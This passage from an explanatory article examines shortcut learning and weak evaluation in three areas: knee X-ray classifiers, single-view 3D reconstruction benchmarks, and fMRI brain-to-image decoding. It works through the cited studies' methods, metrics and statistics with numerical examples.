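The X-rays contained plenty of information that might be related to diet. According to ZME Science, networks could identify a patient's sex with 98.7 per cent accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2 per cent and race with 92.1 per cent. They could also predict the year of the X-ray. However, in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the researchers warn that even if a network can learn such a variable, that doesn't prove it uses the variable for another task.

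When the researchers removed differences such as the site or the manufacturer of the X-ray machine, the networks picked up other patterns. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, published by the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, describes the attempts as only marginally successful. Hill explained that when you prevent a network from learning one of these cues, "it will instead learn another it previously ignored". This fits Lei and colleagues' finding that networks favour the easiest pattern, since a network that can't use that pattern would turn to the next easiest. In the white-patch experiments, by contrast, removing one patch removed the entire shortcut.

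The networks' predictions were better than chance, so the X-rays contained some statistical information about these patients' diets. This does not show that drinking beer changes the knee.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations of a network would reveal a planted cue to someone who didn't know about it. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images, which included hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. When the cue was visible and the researchers knew what to look for, attribution maps could confirm that the network used it. The maps were less effective for the blur, and they sometimes marked a cue that the network didn't use. On images without the cue, maps from networks that relied on it were too similar to maps from normal networks to give a reliable warning. This is expected for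 a tag, since a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not been warned about possible cues couldn't detect the problem using any of the three kinds of explanation. Among those who had been warned, only one kind helped, and only for visible cues. That kind measures how sensitive a network is to a feature the user chooses, so the user has to suspect the feature first.

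Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain information that people don't notice. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, then trained another classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their explanations. When the cue was a small square in pictures of simple shapes, this second classifier was right about 80 per cent of the time from attribution maps and 89 per cent from lists of influential training images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The explanations clearly contained information about the cue, but the classifier had learned from 70 networks that relied on that same cue. Someone had to know the cue to train those networks, so the result doesn't show that the method would find an unknown one.

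The best way to test a suspected cue is to remove it, add it to images of the wrong class or show it alone, and measure the effect. Attribution maps can help to locate the cue but can't replace this test. When no cue is suspected, testing on data from a new source can show that something is wrong, as it did for the pneumonia classifier that failed at new hospitals, but it can't identify the cue. Generating images from the network's weights might reveal a visible cue, and Achara and colleagues suggest searching for sets of images with many errors to find attributes worth testing. Another check, suggested by the knee study, is to train a network on the same images to predict something they shouldn't reveal. If it succeeds, the images contain cues that could also be inflating the score on the real task.

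## Three-dimensional shape from one photograph

The standard benchmark for 3D reconstruction contained a shortcut by accident, unlike most of the shortcuts in the last section, which researchers planted deliberately. The task is to turn a single photograph of an object into a complete 3D model, including the sides the camera didn't see. In *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?* (2019), Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues compared three leading networks with simple methods that only average or look up shapes from the training set, and found that a look-up method got the best average score.

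### Reconstruction and recognition

There are two ways to get a 3D shape from a picture. One is reconstruction, which uses cues such as shading, texture and perspective. For example, a surface often gets darker as it turns away from the light, so its brightness gives a clue to its slope. Reconstruction works for unfamiliar objects, but reveals little about the back of an object.

Recognition identifies the object, for example as a motorcycle, and supplies a stored 3D model of one. The model includes the back of the object, which the photo doesn't show, but its accuracy depends on how closely it matches the object. A network that relies on recognition alone is a template detector. Given a photo of a chair with a bent leg, it would return a chair with straight legs.

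Tatarchenko and colleagues describe the two as ends of a spectrum and expect the best method to combine them. Some use of a prior is legitimate here because the photo doesn't determine the shape of the object's hidden side.

### How the benchmark scored a shape

The benchmark divided space into small cubes called voxels, each either full or empty. The usual score was intersection over union (IoU), the number of voxels that both the true and predicted shapes fill, divided by the number that at least one fills. Suppose the true shape fills 8 voxels, the prediction fills 6, and they share 5. Together they cover 8 + 6 − 5 = 9 voxels, so the IoU is 5/9, or about 0.56. Identical shapes score 1, and shapes that don't overlap score 0.

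### The 2019 comparison

Tatarchenko and colleagues used all 55 classes of ShapeNet, a large collection of computer-made 3D models. Many earlier papers had used only the 13 largest. They randomly assigned 70 per cent of the models in each class to training, 10 per cent to validation and 20 per cent to testing, and rendered each model from five viewpoints. The output was a grid of 128 by 128 by 128 voxels, fine enough to show some detail.

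They tested the networks against two baselines that rely purely on recognition:

- The clustering baseline sorts the training shapes into 500 groups and averages each group. An ordinary image classifier then guesses which group a photo belongs to, and the output is that group's average shape. It's a template detector by design, with 500 templates.
- The retrieval baseline describes each training shape with 512 numbers, so that similar shapes have similar descriptions. A network predicts this description from the photo, and the output is the training shape with the best match.

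They also included an oracle, which looks at the correct answer and picks the training shape closest to it. Nobody could use it in practice, but it shows how well a perfect retrieval method would do. The paper gives these scores for one motorcycle:

| Method | How it produces a shape | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| AtlasNet | Assembles a surface from small patches | 0.38 |
| Octree Generating Networks (OGN) | Fills a voxel grid, with larger cells where nothing changes | 0.46 |
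| Matryoshka Networks | Combines several nested depth maps | 0.47 |
| Clustering | Returns one of 500 average shapes | 0.46 |
| Retrieval | Returns a training shape chosen from the photo | 0.57 |
| Oracle | Returns the training shape closest to the answer | 0.76 |

The results for the whole test set were similar. Retrieval had the highest mean and median IoU of the practical methods, and the best score in 30 of the 55 classes. Clustering beat both AtlasNet and OGN. The oracle scored far higher than every other method.

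For most classes, the networks' shapes looked much like the cluster averages. Clustering did worst on objects such as chairs and tables, because thin legs in slightly different places disappear when averaged. The retrieved shapes usually looked best, since each was a finished 3D model, but their fine details weren't necessarily right.

### What similar scores can prove

An average can hide differences, so Tatarchenko and colleagues also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare how each method's scores were distributed within each class. The test compares the share of each method's results that fall at or below a given score. If 40 per cent of a network's chairs score no more than 0.5, but 55 per cent of the retrieved chairs do, the gap at 0.5 is 0.15. The test finds the largest such gap at any score and calculates the p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of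 scores came from the same distribution. With 100 scores per method, the gap must exceed about 0.19 for the p-value to fall below the usual limit of 0.05.

In the vast majority of classes, the test found no significant difference between the networks and the recognition baselines. It could detect a large difference, since it separated the oracle from the other methods in most classes.

This is evidence, but not proof, that the networks relied on recognition. The test could have missed a real difference, especially in classes with few objects. It also ignores which object received which score. Suppose a network scores 0.8 on one chair and 0.4 on another, while retrieval scores 0.4 on the first and 0.8 on the second. The distributions are identical, although the methods disagree about both chairs. Two different methods may also have similar distributions because some objects are hard for any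 method.

Comparing the output shapes object by object would be more informative. An earlier paper by Shin, Fowlkes and Hoiem provides some evidence of this kind. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2021) recount in *A Dataset-Dispersion Perspective on Reconstruction Versus Recognition in Single-View 3D Reconstruction Networks* that networks in that paper sometimes returned an object from an entirely different category than the one in the picture. A classification error would explain this better than a mistake in reading the shading, which would hardly turn one kind of object into another.

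The abstract of the 2019 paper concludes that the state of the art "does not actually perform reconstruction but image classification". That goes beyond the evidence, which better supports the paper's more cautious wording, that the networks rely primarily on recognition. The comparison did show that the benchmark couldn't distinguish between networks that work out an object's shape from the photograph and networks that look up a known shape.

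### Three faults in the benchmark

Tatarchenko and colleagues blame the way researchers trained and tested these networks. One fault was that ShapeNet aligns all objects of a class to a standard pose, so every chair faces the same way, whatever the angle of the picture. This makes it easy for a network to recognise a chair and output a typical one without working out how the parts in the photo are arranged in space.

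The score, IoU, was also flawed. Most voxels in a solid object are in the interior, while everything distinctive about its shape is on the surface. If a network misses the whole outer layer of a solid cube 100 voxels wide, along with any carving one voxel deep, the IoU is still 98³/100³, or 0.94. For thin parts, IoU penalizes small errors too heavily. If a network reproduces a table top two voxels thick perfectly but places it one voxel too high, the IoU is only 1/3.

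Low and middling IoU scores are also a poor measure of how similar two shapes are. In one of the paper's examples, a car and a visibly different shape have an IoU of 0.59. The retrieval baseline was the best practical method, and half its results scored below 0.43. So the differences between methods were mostly in a range where a higher score doesn't reliably mean a better shape.

The remaining fault was near-duplicates across the training and test sets. A random split can put one office chair in the training set and an almost identical one in the test set. The oracle scored high because a typical test shape had a very similar counterpart in the training set. A network could therefore do well on the test set by returning shapes from its training data. Some brain-scan datasets have a similar overlap.

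Tatarchenko and colleagues left this last problem unsolved, and it persists in other 3D work. *LocateAnyMesh* (2026) covers a different task, finding a given 3D model in a picture. Its training and test objects had different identification numbers, but an audit comparing the objects' features found duplicates of training objects in all three of its simulated test suites. The audit may have missed some duplicates.

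### A different viewpoint and a stricter score

Researchers can fix the alignment problem by training the network to predict the shape as seen from the camera, in viewer-centred coordinates. The correct answer then differs between a photograph of a chair from the left and one of the same chair from the right. Shin and colleagues found that this helped networks with classes they hadn't seen in training.

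When Tatarchenko and colleagues repeated their comparison this way, OGN and Matryoshka Networks did slightly worse, while retrieval got much worse. They couldn't get the clustering baseline to work. The retrieval baseline now had to treat each view of an object as a separate shape, which left it less capacity for each object, so these results don't show that the networks had started to reconstruct.

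In place of IoU, they recommend the F-score, which compares surfaces. It combines two numbers. Precision is the share of the predicted surface that lies within a chosen distance of the true one, and recall is the share of the true surface that lies within that distance of the prediction. The F-score is their harmonic mean:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a network gets a chair's seat and back exactly right but leaves out the legs, which make up 40 per cent of the surface, precision is 1, recall is 0.6 and the F-score is 0.75.

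They prefer the F-score to the Chamfer distance, another common measure, which averages the distance from each point on one surface to the nearest point on the other. The Chamfer distance depends heavily on how far away the wrong parts are. In the paper's example, two chairs have a correct lower half and a completely wrong upper half. Both get an F-score of 0.56, but their Chamfer distances are 0.21 and 0.15.

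With a distance limit of 1 per cent of the grid's width, only a small share of the shapes reached an F-score of 0.5, and retrieval was no longer clearly the best method. OGN and Matryoshka Networks had higher precision than even the oracle, which suggests that they did more than return whole training shapes. However, they often left out parts of the object, and a network can raise its precision by producing only the parts that are likely to be correct.

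### How the training data affects the choice

Zhou and colleagues investigated why networks favour recognition, and they argue that it depends on how varied the training data are. Varied pictures of only a few kinds of shape push a network towards recognition, and varied shapes push it towards reconstruction.

They tested this with 1,000 shapes that gradually turn from a cube into a sphere. In one series of training sets, the target shapes stayed close to the two ends, while the pictures included more and more of the shapes in between. The more varied the pictures were, the more the trained network's outputs gathered into two groups. This makes sense because the network had to match many different pictures with one of two answers. In another series, the pictures stayed varied while the target shapes became more varied, and the outputs spread out.

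To measure this, Zhou and colleagues introduced the dispersion score. It sorts shapes into a fixed number of clusters, each with one member as its centre, and averages the distance from every shape to the centre of its cluster:

DS = (1/N) Σᵢ d(xᵢ, cᵢ)

Here N is the number of shapes, d is the distance between two shapes, and cᵢ is the centre of the cluster that contains shape xᵢ. For example, suppose each shape is a single number and the network's four outputs are 0, 2, 10 and 12. With two clusters centred on 0 and 10, the distances are 0, 2, 0 and 2, so the score is 1. A network that returned only the two centres would score 0.

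On ShapeNet, Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AtlasNet on pictures from a wider and wider range of angles, keeping the target shapes in their standard pose. The Chamfer distance on the test pictures improved, possibly because the training pictures became more like them. But the dispersion score fell, which suggests that the network was relying more on recognition.

They also compared the two coordinate systems. The table gives both measures multiplied by 1,000. A lower Chamfer distance is better, and the true shapes have a dispersion score of 5.68.

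| Network | Dispersion, standard pose | Dispersion, viewer-centred | Chamfer distance, standard pose | Chamfer distance, viewer-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSGN | 1.63 | 2.47 | 6.60 | 5.90 |
| FoldingNet | 2.39 | 3.34 | 7.26 | 5.84 |
| AtlasNet-Sphere | 2.83 | 3.60 | 7.12 | 5.40 |
| AtlasNet-25 | 2.84 | 3.55 | 6.59 | 5.06 |

Viewer-centred training improved both measures for every network, but the outputs still varied much less than the true shapes. Training on 18 views of each object instead of one reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

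A network that produced random shapes would also score well on dispersion. The researchers turned the viewer-centred shapes back to the standard pose before measuring them, so errors in the predicted angle could also have added some spread to those results. The lower Chamfer distances make it unlikely that the extra spread was only noise. Zhou and colleagues caution that the score can't always distinguish recognition from reconstruction.

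### Does the verdict hold for current models?

The best recent models recognise objects and also use the shading in a photograph, but they are still much better at familiar kinds of shape.

The best evidence on both points comes from *Cue3D* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven image-to-3D models by changing one property of the input at a time. For three of the leading models (SF3D, Hunyuan3D-2 and Trellis), replacing an object's surface pattern with random noise or plain grey made little difference as long as the shading stayed intact. Removing the shading worsened all the models' results, even when the original pattern remained. A toy pictured in its normal colours but without shading is usually still easy to recognise, so the worse results suggest that the models had been using the shading to infer shape.

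They then tried random combinations of simple solids, which don't resemble any real object. For Trellis, the Chamfer distance (multiplied by 1,000) was 39.6 on household objects and 78.1 on the random shapes. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because nothing in the photo reveals the back of a random shape. But the error on the visible surface also rose, from 19.8 to 43.2. Random shapes may be inherently harder to reconstruct, so this comparison can't show how much of the increase comes from unfamiliarity.

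In a milder test, Li and colleagues combined parts of different household objects, which left most of the local detail realistic. Joining half of one object to half of another typically raised the error by more than 10 points. Replacing a block of about an eighth of the volume raised it by 20 points for Hunyuan3D-2.

The models also failed in different ways on the random shapes. Those that predict a shape directly from the picture produced smooth, averaged backs. Hunyuan3D-2 and Trellis, which generate shapes with a diffusion model or a similar method, tended to invent symmetrical backs.

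*SAM 3D* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model from Meta, defends the use of recognition, calling it the insight that makes 3D reconstruction possible. It argues that recognition can handle new objects too, because a new object "is made up of parts seen before". An experiment in *Fostering Generalization in Single-view 3D Reconstruction* (2021) supports this. Instead of looking up whole objects, the method matched small patches of a depth map with patches from the training set and assembled the corresponding pieces of 3D shape. The result was roughly right, although a simple search took three hours per shape, compared with about four seconds for a network. A good 3D reconstruction of an unfamiliar object therefore doesn't rule out templates, since the templates may be parts.

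SAM 3D's training data could encourage approximate answers. Few people can build a 3D model from a photograph, so annotators usually chose the best of eight candidates. These came from existing networks and retrieval methods in the early rounds, and mostly from SAM 3D itself later. Annotators rejected poor matches, and artists built models for a small share of the hardest cases. But if a photo showed a dent that none of the candidates had, the training target would lack it too, and training would not reward the network for reproducing it.

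Chen and colleagues also released a benchmark of 1,000 objects in real photographs, ranging from household items to churches and ski lifts. SAM 3D had an F-score of 0.23 at a distance limit of 0.01, while six other current models scored between 0.14 and 0.16. Artists made the reference models from the same single photographs, so they had to guess the hidden sides too, and the low scores don't mean that the visible parts were mostly wrong.

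Neither this comparison nor the main one in *Cue3D* includes a retrieval baseline, so we can't tell from them whether current models would beat one. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (Pu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes nearer to testing this by checking whether generators copy training shapes. It measures the distance from each generated shape to the nearest training shape, and does the same for real shapes held back from training. If the generated shapes are closer, which gives a score below zero, the model is probably copying.

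For chairs, an older generator called LAS-Diffusion scored −7.02 and produced near-exact copies, while the more recent Michelangelo scored 9.25 and produced new designs. Text-to-3D versions of Trellis scored between −0.67 and −2.19 on their own training data, with the largest model scoring lowest. Pu and colleagues consider this limited copying. In a separate experiment, rotating the training shapes reduced copying, raising the score from −3.12 to −1.66 at similar quality. That fits the earlier results with viewer-centred coordinates. However, if the held-back shapes are themselves near-duplicates of training shapes, the test will miss a model that copies.

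Unfamiliar camera angles still reduce accuracy. In *Infer3D*, Kiruga, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested Splatter Image, a fast network that predicts a 3D shape in one pass. On fire hydrants, its error (Chamfer distance) rose from 0.052 at familiar camera positions to 0.733 at unfamiliar ones. Their own method, which searches for a shape and camera position that together reproduce the photo, reached 0.461 at the unfamiliar positions, but it used the true depth map for this test. Without the depth map, on ShapeNet objects turned to unfamiliar angles, it reached 0.137, compared with 0.181 for Splatter Image. The search takes minutes, and it was less accurate than the fast network on familiar views.

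A network can fail on unfamiliar input without relying on a template. When Kiruga and colleagues gave another network, CATSplat, fisheye pictures of rooms, it produced rooms with curved walls. A network that returned a stored room would have produced flat walls. CATSplat had followed the lines in the picture, but it had no way to detect that the lens had bent them.

Kiruga and colleagues also found that the most obvious check on a 3D model, comparing it with the original photo from the same angle, is unreliable. When they tried this on Splatter Image's models of hydrants, the quality of the match separated familiar from unfamiliar camera positions with an AUC of only 0.55, barely better than guessing, because such networks tend to copy the photo onto the side that faces the camera. *Cyc3D* (2026) proposes taking a picture of the 3D model, making a second model from that picture, and checking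 whether the two models agree. This can reveal an unstable guess, but it would miss a network that always returned the same chair, since the two models would match.

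## Images reconstructed from brain scans

Brain-decoding software has less to go on than a 3D network, which receives a photograph of the object. A volunteer looks at a photograph inside a scanner, and the software tries to redraw it from the volunteer's brain activity. Since 2023, the redrawn pictures have often looked like real photographs. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) re-ran two recent methods and an older one to find out how much of the pictures came from the brain. They concluded that the recent methods mostly sorted brain activity into familiar kinds of picture, and that an image generator supplied the rest.

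### From brain activity to a picture

The scans use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into voxels and records a number for each. A translator, often a linear regression, uses these numbers to predict features that describe the picture. A generator then produces an image from the predicted features.

The two recent methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction (Takagi and Nishimoto) and Brain-Diffuser (Ozcelik and VanRullen), first produce a rough image. A diffusion model then makes it realistic, guided by predicted features from CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions. During training, some of the CLIP features come from captions that people wrote for the photographs, so the translator learns to predict how someone would describe the picture.

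The older method, iCNN (2019), uses no captions. It predicts how the inner layers of the image classifier VGG19 would respond to the picture, then adjusts an image until VGG19 responds that way.

Both recent methods had used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which has about 30,000 scans per person, taken while they looked at everyday photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues added Deeprecon, which has about 8,000 scans per person. Its test set includes artificial shapes and photographs of different kinds of object from those in its training photographs. The critics had a stake in the comparison because Deeprecon and iCNN both come from their own laboratory.

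### Simple shapes that came back as realistic scenes

The critics largely reproduced the published results on NSD. Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and content of the test photographs. StableDiffusionReconstruction did slightly worse than originally reported, but still got the content right.

Deeprecon had no captions, so crowd workers wrote five for each training photograph. The recent methods' pictures still looked realistic, but they matched what the person had seen much less closely. Even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic scene. iCNN gave recognisable results on both datasets.

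Deeprecon has fewer scans than NSD and comes from a less powerful scanner, which could explain some of the decline. But iCNN's results show that the scans contained information about the shapes. Poor data also can't explain why the pictures stayed realistic, because a weak signal would give a blur without a strong prior.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test photograph and showed the one most similar to the original by an automatic measure. Choosing this way requires the original, so the result includes information about the photograph that didn't come from the brain scans.

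To see how much this mattered, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across the test photographs. This kept the individual values realistic but removed the information about which photograph the person had seen. When they generated five pictures from each shuffled scan and kept the best, they still got convincing results.

If a single attempt resembles the original by luck with probability p, the chance that at least one of five does is

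1 − (1 − p)⁵

For p = 0.2, the chance is 67 per cent. If a match means getting the right one of 40 equally likely kinds of picture, p is 1/40 and the chance is 12 per cent. The critics' example pictures show that selection can produce convincing results from nothing, but not how often it does. Their evidence also doesn't apply to Brain-Diffuser, whose authors didn't select pictures this way. In a later report, Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures and showed three chosen at random.

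Researchers can also choose which participants' results and which test pictures to show. In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) re-examined a study by Koide-Majima and colleagues, who had reconstructed pictures that people imagined. The study's main figures came from one participant, and the reconstructions for the other participants, shown in the supplement, were noticeably worse. Shirakawa's team ran the published code repeatedly but could not consistently match the quality of the showcased examples.

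Shuffling each voxel separately creates combinations of values that a real brain might never produce. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of work on imagined pictures, recommends using a real scan from another trial instead, which is resample ablation applied to the input. It proposes measuring the drop in score twice, once with a scan for any other picture and once with a scan for another picture in the same category.

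Suppose a method scores 90 per cent with the right giraffe scan, 85 per cent with a scan for a different giraffe, and 50 per cent with a scan for a pizza. Only 5 of the 40 points lost with the pizza scan depend on which giraffe the person saw, and the other 35 depend on the category.

*BrainBits* (2024) passes the brain data through bottlenecks of different sizes and scores the resulting pictures. If a very narrow bottleneck hardly lowers the score, the reconstruction method needs little information from the brain to reach that score.

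### Forty kinds of photograph

To find out why recent methods did so well on NSD, Shirakawa and colleagues mapped its photographs so that those with similar CLIP text features were close together. The photographs formed about 40 clusters, each of which could be described by a single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test photographs fell into largely the same clusters. For many test photographs, an automatic search also found training photographs with a very similar layout, much like the near-duplicate chairs in the 3D benchmark. A decoder could therefore do well by identifying which familiar kind of photograph the person had seen.

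The critics then tested the translator on its own. They compared the features it predicted for each test photograph with the true features of that photograph and of all 8,859 training photographs. The translator succeeded if the test photograph was the best match among the 8,860. With CLIP features, it almost never succeeded. With features from the middle layers of VGG19, which iCNN uses, it did moderately well.

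This test is hard to pass because each cluster has about 220 training photographs on average. A translator that always found the right cluster but couldn't distinguish the photographs within it would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. The result suggests that the CLIP translator captured little about the individual photograph, though it may still have captured the category.

In a third test, the critics predicted a photograph's features after removing its whole cluster from the training data. For a skiing photograph, for instance, they removed every skiing photograph. They checked which of the 40 clusters had average features closest to the prediction. For comparison, they also trained on the same number of photographs with the cluster left in.

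Accuracy fell sharply for all clusters, often to 0 per cent, although random guessing would give 2.5 per cent. The predictions had moved into other clusters. The translator was acting as a classifier with no category for skiing. A smaller training set can't explain the drop, because the comparison used one of the same size.

### Why the usual score stayed high

Researchers usually judge brain decoding by pairwise identification, which compares the prediction with the true picture and one other test picture. The prediction succeeds if it is more similar to the true picture. Random guessing scores 50 per cent. In the test with a removed cluster, the pairwise score often stayed above 50 per cent even though the translator couldn't identify the cluster.

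Suppose a translator that has never seen skiing places every skiing photograph among the surfing photographs. It never identifies the cluster correctly. But skiing resembles surfing more than it resembles pizza or giraffes, so the prediction is still closer to the true photograph than to most others. With 40 equal clusters, it loses to the surfing photographs, wins half the time against other skiing photographs, and could win against the remaining 38 clusters. Its pairwise score would be

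(0 + 0.5 + 38)/40 = 96 per cent

A translator that recognises the right category can also score well without capturing any other detail. If the test set has k equal categories, and the translator wins a share q of comparisons with pictures from other categories, its expected score is

A = 0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q

If it always wins those comparisons (q = 1), it scores 75 per cent with two categories and 95 per cent with ten.

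Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, show the weakness of such tests with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result if the reconstruction is genuine divided by its probability if it is spurious. In their illustration, 95 per cent of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90 per cent of spurious ones. The ratio is about 1.06, so a realistic appearance is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine.

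If a spurious reconstruction wins a pairwise comparison half the time, a genuine one can win at most twice as often, so a single win is weak evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. Picking the true picture from 100 similar candidates is a stronger test, because a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90 per cent of the time and a spurious one 1 per cent, which is 90 times as often. Many pairwise comparisons also give stronger evidence than one, but if the other pictures come from different categories, they are only evidence that the decoder captured the category.

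The score becomes even less informative if it uses the same features that the method tried to match. Koide-Majima and colleagues scored their pictures this way. When Shirakawa and colleagues ran their method with CLIP features alone, the pictures looked quite unlike the originals. Pairwise identification accuracy was still about 75 per cent when measured with CLIP features, but near chance with pixels.

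### Output dimension collapse

Shirakawa and colleagues trace the translator's failure to a property of linear regression that they call output dimension collapse. Ridge regression, the version many decoders use, minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Let each row of X be a training scan, and let the same row of Y hold the features of the picture the person saw. The best weights are

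W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, I is the identity matrix, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. For a new scan x, the predicted features are

ŷ = Wᵀx = Yᵀm = Σᵢ mᵢyᵢ

where m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x contains one number for each training picture, and yᵢ is the list of features of training picture i. The new scan affects only the weights mᵢ. The features themselves all come from the training pictures, so the prediction can never leave their span, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Better brain data wouldn't change this.

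Take a case with two clusters, in which each picture has only two features. Every training picture is a giraffe at (1, 0) or an aeroplane at (−1, 0). If the weights on the giraffes add up to G and those on the aeroplanes to A, the prediction is

ŷ = (G − A, 0)

The predicted second feature is zero for every possible scan. If the person looks at a pizza, whose features are (0, 1), the closest possible prediction is (0, 0), halfway between a giraffe and an aeroplane. The deep networks trained on two digits similarly returned mixtures of the two for new inputs. Here the generator would turn the mixture into a realistic picture, which makes the failure harder to see.

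Real giraffes differ from one another, so suppose the second feature varies by about 0.01 either way in training. The training pictures now span the whole plane, and the pizza becomes possible to predict. Zhang and colleagues point out in their review that the span is a strict limit only when there are fewer training pictures than features. Otherwise, the limit comes from how strongly the regression shrinks rare kinds of variation.

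The regression transmits a fraction k = v/(v + n) of each feature, where v is the feature's variance and n is the noise variance. Suppose the noise in the scan has a typical size of 0.1 for both features, so n is 0.01. The first feature has a variance of 1, so the regression transmits 99 per cent of it. The second has a variance of 0.0001, so the regression transmits only 1 per cent. The prediction for the pizza is (0, 0.01), almost the same as before.

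Nonlinear translators don't necessarily avoid the problem. Shirakawa and colleagues suggest that their flexibility may make them fit the training clusters even more closely.

### More varied training pictures

If a lack of variety causes the collapse, more varied training data should help. The critics tested this in a simulation with 500,000 training examples. When these came from only a few clusters, a ridge regression never identified examples from a new cluster, so more scans of the same kinds of picture would not have helped. As the critics spread the same number of examples over more clusters, the regression became as accurate on new clusters as on familiar ones.

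The number of training clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of features, because the regression could combine directions it had learned separately. The clusters therefore didn't have to fill the whole space of possible pictures. However, the simulated brain activity was a linear function of the features plus noise, which suits a linear regression, and real brain activity may not fit that model as well.

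A 2008 experiment by Miyawaki and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. They used only 400 random patterns to train separate decoders for the contrast in different parts of a 10 by 10 grid. Together, the decoders reconstructed letters and geometric shapes that hadn't appeared in training. Because each decoder handled only a small part of the image, the method could in principle produce any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns.

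Too few training pictures can also cause the collapse, even if they are varied. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) measures this by finding the point in the span of the training pictures closest to the true features. No prediction from an ordinary linear translator can be closer. In the pizza example with exact clusters, a prediction of (0.5, 0) has a squared error of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, of which 1 is unavoidable.

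They trained an ordinary linear translator on Deeprecon's 1,200 training photographs, using about a million features per picture. Unavoidable error made up 70 per cent of the total error for natural photographs and 40 per cent for artificial shapes. This check needs no brain data beyond the existing predictions, so other researchers could easily apply it to their own decoders.

Sparse regression is a possible remedy. It chooses a different small set of voxels for each feature, so the predictions can fall outside the span of the training features. Otsuka and colleagues found only a modest improvement on real scans, probably because of noise, and no improvement with CLIP features.

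### Would perfect brain data be enough?

A decoder can also lose detail after the translator, in the generator. To test this, Shirakawa and colleagues skipped the brain data and gave each generator the true features of the original photograph. This recovery check shows the best picture the generator could produce with a perfect translator.

Both recent methods produced pictures that had similar content to the originals but didn't look like them. iCNN's pictures closely resembled the originals. In Brain-Diffuser, the features for the rough first image were enough to recover much of the original, but the CLIP features led to large changes. The diffusion model therefore replaced detail that an earlier stage could have kept.

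The check has to use the same generator as the decoder, because a generator with a stronger prior can recover a picture from less information. When the critics adjusted pixels directly, they could recover pictures reasonably well from about the 11th of VGG19's 19 layers. With a generator trained on natural images, they could do so from the 15th.

Whether the lost detail matters depends on the purpose. The critics accept that pictures drawn from text features can usefully illustrate what a person was looking at, for example in communication, but they object to calling these pictures reconstructions. If someone sees a particular red bus and the decoder draws a different one, it has still decoded "bus" from brain activity.

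### Newer decoders and unfamiliar categories

A group not involved in the original critique has since confirmed the problem in newer methods. In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested Brain-Diffuser and two later decoders, MindEye2 and Brain-IT. They removed a broad category, such as animals, from one person's training data, then tested the decoder on photographs from that category. They repeated this for four people and twelve categories.

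Besides pairwise identification, the evaluation used an object detector to check whether the reconstructed picture contained the right object. If the original photograph showed a zebra, for example, the detector had to find a zebra in the reconstruction.

| Decoder | Pairwise score (CLIP), category in training | Pairwise score (CLIP), category removed | Right object, category in training | Right object, category removed | Right object, synthetic scans added |
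|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 91.7% | 82.5% | 33.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| MindEye2 | 93.0% | 83.5% | 44.3% | 9.6% | 28.8% |
| Brain-IT | 95.0% | 91.9% | 49.5% | 31.2% | 38.6% |

When a category was removed from their training scans, Brain-Diffuser and MindEye2 lost almost four fifths of their ability to draw the right object, though their pairwise scores stayed above 80 per cent. Brain-IT kept 63 per cent of its ability, so the weakness varies between decoders. MindEye2 and Brain-IT also train on scans from other people, who had seen the removed category, but this didn't make up for the missing scans. Removing the same number of photographs from other categories made almost no difference.

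The last column shows a partial remedy. Kim and colleagues trained an encoder, a network that predicts a person's brain activity from a picture. They used it to create synthetic scans for photographs in the removed category, then added the scans to the decoder's training data. The encoder could handle the unfamiliar category because it was built on a vision network that had learned from a wide range of pictures.

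In a check on one person, training on correctly matched synthetic scans restored 64 per cent of the decoder's lost ability to draw the right object. Pairing the same photographs with synthetic scans for other pictures restored only 12 per cent. The decoder therefore had to learn which brain activity goes with the new category, not just see more pictures. But the synthetic scans put the category back into training, so the improvement doesn't show that decoders can draw kinds of object missing from their training.

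### Pictures that people imagine

Decoding imagined pictures is even harder, because the brain signal is weaker and most decoders train only on pictures people have seen. The review by Zhang and colleagues brings together results from two studies by Kneeland and colleagues. Human judges saw the original picture and chose between the decoder's picture and one the same decoder had made from different brain activity. The generator's prior helped both pictures equally, so looking realistic gave neither an advantage. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

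| Decoder | Seen pictures | Imagined pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MindEye1 | 84.3% | 73.0% |
| MIRAGE | 84.2% | 78.3% |
| MindEye2 | 83.1% | 57.0% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| iCNN | 74.5% | 66.2% |
| StableDiffusionReconstruction | 49.6% | 52.9% |

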